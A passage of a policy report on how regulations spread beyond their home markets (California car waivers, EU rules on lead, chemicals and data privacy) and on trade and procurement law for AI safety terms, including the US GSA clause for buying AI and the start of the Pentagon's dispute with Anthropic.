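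According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the three waivers had allowed California to phase out new petrol cars by 2035, require a growing share of zero-emission trucks and tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not cover waivers. Congress cancelled all three anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. The decision also affected states such as Oregon, which can adopt the stricter standards only if California has a waiver (Oregon Department of Justice, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*).

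Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state rules. The German carmakers Vogel describes behaved differently, but they faced a different kind of rule. Once a company has designed a converter, it can put it in every car. Meeting a quota for electric car sales gives it much less to apply elsewhere, because an electric car sold in Los Angeles does not change the petrol car sold in Houston. California's quota started at 35% of 2026 models, and drivers in several states that copied it were buying far fewer electric cars than Californians were.

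California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes EPA's filing in reply: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law." At a hearing in February 2026, the judge seemed open to dismissing at least some of the states' claims, according to *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026). In July, an appeals court let three groups representing carmakers or dealers join the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The case was still undecided in early November.

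Meanwhile, EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, for cars and for small engines such as those in lawnmowers, and relabelled another two in July. One of the June waivers was more than fifteen years old. California sued again, and this time won an early ruling. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* reports that on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to "restore the status quo" while the case continued. The administration appealed on 15 September, and on 4 November the Senate majority leader and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure. Shepardson reports that repeal would have indefinitely barred California from regulating tailpipe emissions.

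California may still win both cases. But carmakers plan new models several years ahead, so a rule contested in court during those years influences their plans somewhat less, even if it survives. Congress has similar power over state AI laws. No higher government can override EU laws, though member states can weaken them.

### Lead in electronics

The EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances directive (RoHS), which took effect in July 2006, bans the sale of most electrical equipment that contains more than a trace of certain substances. The original six included lead, mercury and cadmium. Lead is limited to 0.1% by weight of each "homogeneous material", meaning a material that cannot be mechanically separated any further. Unless an exemption applies, a laptop with one solder joint containing 0.2% lead therefore cannot legally be sold in the EU, however little lead the laptop contains overall.

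Solder was the hardest part to change. For decades, electronics companies had joined components with an alloy of tin and lead that melts at 183°C. The usual replacement melts at about 217°C, so circuit boards and their components had to withstand higher temperatures during soldering.

A capacitor maker sells the same part by the million, often through distributors, and may not know which ones will end up in a German television. To keep selling a leaded version, it would have needed a second part number, separate stock and records to prove that nobody had mixed the two. The distributor and the television's assembler would have needed the same, so the cost of a separate version recurred at each step in the chain. One mistake could also stop the finished product at the border. In 2001, for example, the Dutch authorities held up about 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles because their cables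 contained more cadmium than a national rule allowed. Sony then began to audit the materials its suppliers used.

RoHS did not cover aircraft and weapons, and some large manufacturers of them wanted to keep using leaded parts. They distrusted the new finishes because pure tin can grow tiny metal whiskers that cause short circuits. Many suppliers stopped making leaded parts anyway, and some defence contractors paid to have new components recoated with lead solder. Despite its enormous budget, the US military buys too small a share of the world's electronic parts to have kept the leaded versions in production.

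The evidence for this spillover comes mostly from the industry's own accounts. Japanese electronics companies had also started removing lead in the late 1990s, before the EU acted, so RoHS may have sped up and completed a change already under way.

China, South Korea and India later passed laws with similar limits, though China's first version, in 2007, mainly required labels. California bans the sale of certain devices with screens if their heavy metals would keep them out of the EU under RoHS. Exporters had little reason to fight these laws, since their products already complied.

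### Chemicals

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with an agency in Helsinki and supply safety data, with more tests for larger amounts. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. The EU can also restrict the most dangerous ones. Anyone who supplies a product with more than 0.1% of a listed substance must tell business customers. To know whether its phones contain one, a manufacturer has to ask its suppliers, who have to ask theirs, including factories in countries with no such law.

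Registering a chemical with the European Chemicals Agency does not change the chemical. The test results can help regulators elsewhere, but the companies that paid for the tests own the data and usually charge others to use it.

South Korea and Turkey modelled laws on REACH, and Britain kept a nearly complete copy when it left the EU. But Britain lost access to the agency's full database, which holds the information the law exists to collect, and companies objected to paying again for data they had already submitted. The British government has repeatedly postponed its deadlines.

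### What websites did after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation covers every company based in the EU and foreign companies that target people there. It does not cover websites based outside the EU that serve only people outside it, so any change in those sites could be a spillover from the regulation.

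In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They recorded, mostly every two weeks, which outside domains each homepage contacted, such as advertising networks and visitor counters. These contacts can pass on data about the visitor, and some set cookies designed to recognise the same device again. They grouped the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site had an EU audience, then estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

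| Owner | Audience | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a de facto spillover, but a small one. The average site in that group contacted about 15 outside domains, so it dropped roughly a third of one. The drop was also brief. By mid-November these sites were contacting far more outside domains than before the GDPR, and their use of cookies had returned to its old level by October. (Cookies then fell in all four groups, possibly because of new tracking protection in the Safari and Firefox browsers.)

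The study had no control group of sites unaffected by the GDPR, so other events may explain part of the change. Many site owners outside the EU were also unsure whether the law applied to them, so some of the 2.2% may reflect fear of a European fine rather than a judgment that treating everyone alike was cheaper.

Frankenreiter collected weekly versions of 693 privacy policies and scored a random sample of them on nine things the GDPR requires. By October 2018, the 150 American and other non-EU sites in that sample met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Of these sites, 52 promised Europeans more than half of the nine, but only 10 did so for Americans. Amazon rewrote the policy for its European sites and left the American one alone, and WhatsApp did much the same.

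Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites, and they think the cost of running two standards explains the spillovers they found. However, the share of firms with a single policy is a poor measure of how many Americans gained European protection, because one policy can give users different rights depending on where they live. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same text, which said that only users in Europe could exercise certain rights.

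Later measurements of tracking also show a large gap. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited popular global sites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. The 420 sites that loaded in every country made an average of 4.8 connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. Of these sites, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues describe the result as mainly a "Brussels shield", because EU law protects people in Europe but does little for anyone else. Even the 119 sites are weak evidence of spillover, since a site can show an American a banner but start tracking before the visitor clicks on it.

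### Facebook's users and the blocked newspapers

In April 2018 Facebook announced new privacy protections for users everywhere and also changed the contract for most of them. Members outside the United States and Canada had an agreement with Facebook Ireland, which would have put almost 1.9 billion people under the GDPR. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reported that Facebook was moving 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, out of the Irish company's terms. They would instead have an agreement with the head office in California under US law, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach*. The largest possible GDPR fine, based on Facebook's 2017 revenue, was about $1.6 billion.

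A user in Brazil could therefore see the same privacy settings as one in France, but could not rely on the GDPR if Facebook later removed them. Companies can end a de facto spillover like this when it no longer suits them.

Some American publishers left the European market. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked European visitors when the GDPR took effect, and more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable there that August. A local American newspaper earns almost nothing from readers in Europe, so even a modest legal bill could exceed M. USA Today made a separate version for Europeans, with no tracking and pages about a tenth of the usual size, but kept the slower version for its American readers.

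### Copies of the law

Graham Greenleaf, a legal scholar who tracks data privacy laws, found them in 162 countries by early 2023. Fewer are modelled on the GDPR, because many predate it and some follow an earlier EU directive. There is no agreed count of those modelled on it, because legislators often copy only parts. Brazil's 2018 law is among the closest copies.

*Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) attributes the spread of EU-style data protection law partly to the growing appeal of its ideas and partly to its form, since a single text covers every industry and is easy for other countries to adapt. The EU also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own, which gave Japan and South Korea a reason to strengthen theirs. These explanations could hold even if companies had not lobbied their own governments for similar laws.

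Legislators can copy the EU's privacy law, but not its regulators' staff, budgets or habits. By March 2026, European authorities had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, to companies that used data without a proper legal basis. Yu and colleagues found that Brazil's authority had mostly punished data breaches, often by public bodies, rather than tracking. South Korea requires consent much as the EU does, yet 75.9% of the popular South Korean sites in the same study contacted at least one tracker, and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner.

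### What a separate version costs

The EU wrote both RoHS and the GDPR for roughly the same large market, so market size cannot explain why lead-free parts spread so much further than privacy rights. Many companies would have had to manage two separate stocks to go on selling leaded parts. To limit privacy rights to EU visitors, a website only needs to look up where each visitor is, and it can buy software to do that. OneTrust, which sells consent-management tools, runs a location service that sites contacted in 23.6% of the visits that Yu and colleagues checked.

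Cars fall in between. A carmaker controls its own assembly line and already builds many variants, but it has to design and certify an engine again for each set of limits. The cost was low enough that carmakers sold most of their European cars without catalytic converters for years, but they still preferred a single US standard to having a growing number of states adopt California's rules.

The cost of extending the stricter version also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cost of separation. Lead-free solder added little to the price of a television once factories had changed their equipment, while a website that gave everyone European privacy rights could lose advertising income on each visitor who refused tracking. Even where companies did extend GDPR rights to Americans, Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of separation was the reason, and suggests that some wanted good publicity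 or a reputation for privacy.

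## What trade and procurement law lets a buyer or regulator demand

Governments' AI safety conditions must comply with trade and procurement laws, which exist largely to stop governments from favouring local companies. Under these laws, a buyer is fairly free to set safety requirements for the model it is paying for, but much less free to tell the developer how to run the rest of its business.

### Government purchases at the WTO

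Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat imported goods worse than domestic ones. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* explains that this promise does not cover what governments buy for their own use. The WTO's agreement on services has a similar exemption. A country that has signed no further agreement can therefore tell its ministries to buy only local software.

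Some members have also signed the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), which opens their public contracts to one another's companies. It has a little over twenty parties, counting the EU and its 27 countries as one. The United States and Britain belong, and Gide's *EU agreements with third countries in matters of public procurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Israel and Japan as well. India is only an observer. China is negotiating to join but, according to Djaghe's *WTO Procurement Agreement*, insists on transitional measures that the GPA reserves for developing countries. Each party lists the agencies, goods and services it will open up, and the agreement doesn't cover smaller contracts.

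The WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* forbids specifications and test procedures that create "unnecessary obstacles to international trade". Buyers, like regulators under WTO rules, should prefer performance standards where appropriate and use international standards where they exist. Trade deals often repeat these rules. Lewik's *Article 199 Technical specifications and tender documentation* reproduces one such clause, agreed by the EU and Canada. A specification may cover a product's safety and how the supplier makes it.

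Suppose a Canadian ministry requires a chatbot to refuse 99% of requests for help with a nerve agent, in a test that any developer can take. A foreign bidder would have little ground for complaint. It would have a stronger case if the ministry accepted results only from a Canadian laboratory when foreign ones were just as competent. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) also forbids a buyer from taking advice on a specification from a company with a stake in the contract if that would shut out competition. This makes AI specifications harder to write, because many of the people who know how to test the models work for the developers.

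The GPA's security exception lets a government take any action "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms, or when a purchase is indispensable for national security or defence. This leaves much of the judgment to the government, but probably not all of it, because in 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review a government's use of similar words in the agreement on goods. The exception should cover a model that plans military operations. It would be hard to apply to a translation tool for the tax office. For that, a government would do better to rely on a separate exception for measures necessary to protect public safety, life or health.

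WTO enforcement is weak. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. But the GPA requires each party to let suppliers challenge purchases before a domestic court or review body, and for most agencies such a challenge is a more realistic risk than a WTO case.

### Shrimp, turtles and methods used abroad

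The exemption for government purchases doesn't cover market access rules. The best-known WTO dispute over how foreign producers make a product concerned shrimp, which look and taste the same whether or not the boat that caught them also drowned sea turtles.

In 1987 the United States required its own shrimp trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net, or to limit towing times where many turtles were dying. A later law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harmed turtles, unless the US government certified the exporting country. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The United States did not contest that it was restricting imports, but relied on an exception for measures that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources.

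In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the turtle rule could come under this exception, so a country may sometimes restrict imports because of how they were produced abroad. The United States lost because of how it had applied the rule. Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* explains that exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same policy as the United States. The United States refused shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from an uncertified country. It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but did not negotiate seriously with the four that complained, and it gave some Caribbean and Atlantic countries three years to adapt while others got four months.

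The United States kept the ban but changed its guidelines to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness and individual shipments caught with the device. It also opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised measure and lost in 2001. According to IATP, a campaign group on trade and farming, the ban could stay as long as the United States made "ongoing serious good faith efforts" to reach an agreement. It did not have to reach one, because that requirement would have let any one country defeat the measure by refusing to sign.

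An AI law drafted with this case in mind would accept foreign safety tests that are as good as the domestic ones, and it would admit a developer that meets the standard even if its home country has no AI law. A law that applies equally to domestic and foreign developers may not need an exception. If it did, the government defending it would probably have to show that the law was *necessary* to protect life or health, which is harder than showing that it *relates to* conservation. A complaining government could contest this by proposing a less restrictive measure that would work as well.

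It is also unclear which WTO rules apply to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers and lets customers query it seems to be supplying a service, and the WTO's services agreement binds each member mainly in the sectors it has listed. A model built into a medical device is part of a good, so the more detailed rules on product regulations would apply. A model that customers download and run themselves could be argued to be either a good or a service.

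### The Dutch coffee machines

EU law has a stricter rule for public buyers, who must link every condition to what they are buying. The leading case began in 2008, when the Dutch province of North Holland asked for bids to supply coffee machines, tea and coffee. It wanted ingredients with the EKO label for organic food and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade. The European Commission thought this broke procurement law and took the Netherlands to court.

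The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-368/10 Commission v Netherlands* (2012) accepted that a public buyer may ask for organic or fair-trade products. Fair trade concerns the terms on which growers sell their crop, which can't be detected in the coffee itself. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the criterion was still acceptable because it covered only the ingredients the province was buying, not the bidders' general purchasing policy.

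The province still lost, partly because it had named the labels. It should have set out the detailed requirements behind the labels, so that suppliers without one could prove they met those requirements. It had also required bidders to follow "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business", which the Court found too vague and not a kind of technical ability a buyer was allowed to demand.

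The 2014 directive on public contracts relaxed the rule on labels. A buyer may now require a label if its criteria are open and objective and the buyer accepts equivalents. Requirements must still be linked to the purchase, but they can cover the production process even when it leaves no trace in the product. According to the directive's preamble, conditions about general corporate policy lack this link, so a buyer may not require bidders to have a particular policy on social or environmental responsibility.

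### A model and its developer

A European health ministry could therefore require the model it buys to pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring the developer to have a company-wide safety framework, yet all nine laws and codes that CSIS compared call for one. A regulator can impose that requirement by statute, but a public buyer who copies it into a contract may be breaking procurement law.

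The same distinction applies to other safety practices.

| Practice | Easier to justify | Harder to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The model on offer passes a set test | The developer tests every model it trains |
| Protecting weights | The developer secures the model on offer | The developer secures all its models |
| Incident reports | The supplier reports accidents involving the model on offer | The supplier reports accidents involving any of its models |
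| Audit | An auditor checks compliance with the contract | An auditor reviews the whole company |

The limit may matter less for AI than for coffee. A province that buys fair-trade coffee affects only the coffee it buys, while a developer often serves thousands of customers from one set of weights, so securing those weights for a ministry secures them for everyone who uses the model. But the demands in the middle column do not apply to models that the developer keeps for its own use, which may be its most capable ones.

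A demand to protect the purchased model's weights could plausibly be treated as a condition on how the service is produced, like fair terms for coffee growers. It could also be treated as a demand about the company's general security, since the ministry gets the same answers whether or not a thief has a copy. The coffee judgment supports the first reading, because the Court did not require the criterion to change the product itself. Conditions on production must still be proportionate to the contract's value and aims, so a town that spends €20,000 a year on a chatbot could hardly demand defences against the €1 million attack in the EU's code for AI developers.

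### The planned EU reform

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2014 directives with a single regulation, which would keep the requirement of a link to the purchase. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office, a campaign group, complains in *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026) that the requirement is "carried over largely unchanged".

The required link between a condition and the contract may become clearer. A leaked summer draft of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on Public Procurement* said that the link could be direct or indirect, and that an indirect link would exist if a condition specifically affected how the supplier prepared or produced what the contract covered. *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, a note on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that this would settle any remaining doubt about conditions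 on supply chains. It would also help a ministry set conditions on how a developer trains and stores the purchased model, but it would not help much with demands about the whole company.

Another part of the draft would let buyers exclude a supplier they consider too unreliable to handle risks to security or public safety. A buyer could perhaps use this against a developer with a history of having its model weights stolen. However, McCann FitzGerald expects the test to be hard to apply consistently when it rests on a broad risk assessment instead of proven misconduct.

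The European Commission's proposed procurement regulation would normally require quality to count for at least 30% of a bid's score, according to the Commission press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). Buyers would choose the quality criteria themselves, so AI safety could get all of those points or none. It would compete with environmental and social criteria and with a new preference for European suppliers.

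That preference makes membership of the GPA more valuable. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains that buyers could limit a contract to companies from the EU and countries that have a procurement agreement with it. They could reject a Chinese developer however safe its model was. American developers can generally rely on the GPA, but the Commission could restrict their access if it found that the United States had broken its commitments to European bidders.

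The proposed regulation is unlikely to be adopted before late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. It would apply only two years after it enters into force, so the 2014 rules will probably govern European AI purchases until the end of the decade.

### American states as customers and regulators

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state may not discriminate against or unduly burden trade with other states. Courts do not apply the second rule when a state is a "market participant", meaning that it buys or sells like a private business. It may then choose its suppliers, and even favour local ones. A state has less freedom when it regulates, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farms are.

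Federal law can override a state's purchasing rules even when the state is acting as a customer. Wisconsin refused to do business for three years with any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wis. Dept. of Indus. v. Gould, Inc.* (1986), the state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices found that the scheme's purpose was to enforce labour law, a job Congress had given to a federal board, and that Wisconsin had added its own punishment. They also worried that other states would copy the scheme, since at least four had passed similar laws.

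Massachusetts lost in much the same way in Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000). In 1996 it had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Congress passed its own sanctions three months later and let the president adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it went further than the federal sanctions and weakened the president's bargaining power. The EU and Japan had also complained at the WTO that the law broke the GPA because a company's business in Burma had nothing to do with its ability to supply Massachusetts. The WTO never ruled, because an American court had already blocked the law.

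A state's purchasing condition is more likely to survive a legal challenge when it serves a particular project. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require every contractor on the clean-up of Boston Harbor to accept a union agreement, as a private owner might do to avoid strikes. But in *Chamber of Commerce of United States v. Brown* (2008), the Court struck down California provisions that stopped employers from spending state money on campaigns for or against unions, because the provisions set general labour policy and had little to do with efficient purchasing.

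The rulings in Gould and Crosby both depended on a federal statute. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, although the executive branch has been pressing states to hold back from regulating it. For now, a state that refuses to buy models that fail a safety test runs little risk of preemption by a federal statute. If Congress did pass such a law, a state ban on buying from any developer that had broken it would be much more like Wisconsin's scheme in Gould. The state could call the ban an ordinary check on a supplier's reliability, but a court could equally see it as an extra punishment for breaking the federal law.

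A state can also lose its protection as a market participant if a contract controls conduct too far outside the sale. In a 1984 Supreme Court case about Alaska's practice of selling timber only to buyers who would process it in the state, four justices wrote that a state cannot use a sale to regulate a market in which it is not trading. On that view, California may require safeguards in the chatbots it buys, but it would have trouble defending a clause controlling what the developer sells to a bank in Texas. The developer can still choose to give the bank the same safeguards.

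## What governments now require of the AI they buy

The US government's general rules for buying AI mostly concern who may use government data, where a model comes from and whether its answers are politically neutral. Suppliers must report when they weaken a model's safety guardrails, but the rules don't require them to test the model for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on how it could use a model, and punished the developer that refused. European, British and local buyers pay more attention to harm to the public, though mostly through voluntary documents.

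### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025 to replace a pair from the Biden administration. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that uses a model to help decide who gets a disability benefit, for example, must test the model before use and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, have a person oversee it and give applicants a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using such systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

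These rules protect people from bad decisions, but whether they apply depends on how the agency uses the model. They would not cover a health department that used the same model to sort its email, even if the model could also help someone make a pathogen. The duties also fall on the agency, so a supplier encounters them only when the agency asks for documents or for access to run tests.

M-25-22 deals with suppliers and applies to purchases that agencies have put out to bid since autumn 2025. Agencies must forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. They should also buy American AI where they can and avoid depending on a single supplier. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and M-25-22 excludes common products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

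### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion.

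OMB issued M-26-04, its guidance on the order, in December 2025. Contracts for language models must make compliance with the principles material to eligibility and payment, so a supplier that falsely says it complies could be sued under the False Claims Act. Agencies must also obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report bad answers, and a system card or similar document describing the model and its limits.

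The truthfulness principle has some connection with safety, since a model that invents a drug dose can hurt a patient. The system card may be more useful for safety, because frontier developers usually report their tests for dangerous capabilities there. An agency checking for political bias may therefore also receive evidence about a model's biological weapons risk, but M-26-04 contains no instruction to act on it.

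### GSA's first draft

GSA, the government's central buying agency, turned these policies into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March.

Under the draft, the government would own whatever its staff typed into an AI system, whatever the system produced in reply, and any version of the model customised for the contract. The supplier could not use the data to improve its models or plan its advertising. Its employees could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the government could see a log of each time they did. At the end of the contract, the supplier would have to delete everything and certify the deletion in writing.

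OMB had told agencies to favour American AI, but GSA's draft would have banned all other AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. Suppliers would have found this very hard to comply with, since most commercial software contains open-source code from contributors in many countries. They would also have had to tell their American customers whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government, such as the EU's AI Act.

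Another term would have weakened safety measures. The draft required suppliers to let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. But many developers run separate filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers. A developer can switch off such a filter without changing the model, and the draft seemed to require this whenever the request served a lawful government purpose. An agency and a supplier could negotiate different licence terms for a particular order, but they could not waive the ban on foreign AI.

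The draft appeared a week after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from a law firm, says the dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes".

### Who can answer for a model

GSA had meant to add the clause in Refresh 31, an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the main set of contracts through which agencies buy commercial goods and services. Industry objections delayed it, and the next update, on 4 June, also left it out, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32*.

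GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Its new title referred to data within large language models instead of AI systems in general (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says that GSA pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, let suppliers keep trade secrets out of their documentation, and promised them written notice and a chance to fix problems before it ended a contract for cause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed a move from an outright ban on foreign AI towards risk-based screening.

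The revision created a new problem with flow-down terms. The March draft had made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided or operated the AI. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft divided these companies into four roles (developer, service provider, integrator and operator), each with its own flow-down terms.

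More than 75 comments on the clause had arrived by early August. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, whose software lets customers run other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause and called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it did not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell through GSA, made a similar point in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), saying that its members could not, for example, guarantee the neutrality of someone else's model.

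Nvidia was worried about companies that publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Such a company may have no contract with the government or its suppliers and may never see government data. It has no reason to sign a flow-down term, so a contractor that needed its signature could not use the model. ACT (2026), which represents software companies, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that do not host services.

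These companies had money at stake, but a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing when a contractor uses it has no sales to lose.

### The final clause

GSA released the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before the formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it was to take effect on 19 October, but that officials could use it sooner and add it to existing contracts. GSA can rescind the deviation, or replace it with a permanent regulation after more public comment.

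The clause covers products that take in or produce government data and have a language model as a material feature. These include chatbots and agents, as well as AI-enabled document tools, which M-25-22 does not include. The clause does not normally cover a contractor's internal use of AI. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley.

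GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor now has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Suppose two contractors each supply a chatbot. One sends every question to the model developer's servers, so the developer receives government data and must accept the clause. The other downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. That model's developer never sees the data and so has no obligations to the government, but the contractor is still responsible for meeting the clause.

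Contractors also do not have to pass on the foreign ownership and control limits for open-source components or "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers of leading models do this, so the exception probably covers very little.

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But suppliers must still provide documents and test methods related to the principles on request, and the government may check a model for "unsolicited ideological content". The presidential order also remains in force. Quinn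 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still use the wording to put political pressure on a supplier, but with less scope than before.

Suppliers also limited their liability if the government ends an order for cause. They owe at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system. In return, the government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem.

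GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in Refresh 34 on 6 November, though it is unclear whether it kept to that date.

### How much of the clause concerns safety

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends several of the clause's terms to private buyers. The table sorts the main terms by how they relate to safety.

| Subject | What the final clause requires | Connection with safety |
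|---|---|---|
| End of contract | The supplier permanently deletes government data and customised models | None; it protects the government's information |
| Foreign control | The supplier meets limits on a model's origin and ownership | Indirect; a foreign government might tamper with a model, but American models can be dangerous too |
| Accuracy | The supplier makes reasonable efforts to have the model answer factually and admit uncertainty | Some, where a wrong answer could hurt someone |
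| New versions | The supplier tries to give the agency 30 days to test a major new version before it withdraws the old one, or 15 days for a minor one | Some, if the agency tests for more than convenience |
| Agents | The supplier provides a summary of the steps the system recorded | Some; it helps to reconstruct an accident |
| Violations | The contractor reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Depends on the term violated |
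| Government tests | The agency may run its own benchmarks, including for safety | Direct, if the agency uses the right |
| Weaker guardrails | The supplier reports a material weakening within seven days of identifying it | Direct |

The requirement to notify the government of weaker guardrails comes closest to a safety rule for frontier developers, but the seven days start when the supplier notices the change, which may be long after the update that caused it. If a developer updates its model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that the new version gives more help with cyberattacks, it has until 27 March to tell the government. The government can then suspend its own use, while the developer continues to sell that version to everyone else.

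The clause omits most of what the laws and codes for frontier developers have in common. It does not require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release. An agency may run a safety benchmark on the finished product, but the clause sets no passing score. The supplier must delete weights that it fine-tuned for the government, but has no duty to protect its main model's weights from theft.

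The clause also does not cover incidents involving other customers. The March draft required reports of security incidents within 72 hours, and the final text requires reports of violations of the clause. Under either version, the developer might not have to report a private customer's use of the model to attack a hospital. The clause does not require an outside audit of the developer or a public safety framework.

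Many of these omissions follow from the clause's purpose of protecting government data. They also fit the pattern in the first section, where buyers ask for protections for themselves. OMB or Congress could add duties that protect others, but neither of OMB's memoranda does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest American dispute over AI purchasing terms began when the Defense Department found Anthropic's safety limits too strict. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks. Anthropic accepted most military uses but ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and mass surveillance of people in the United States.

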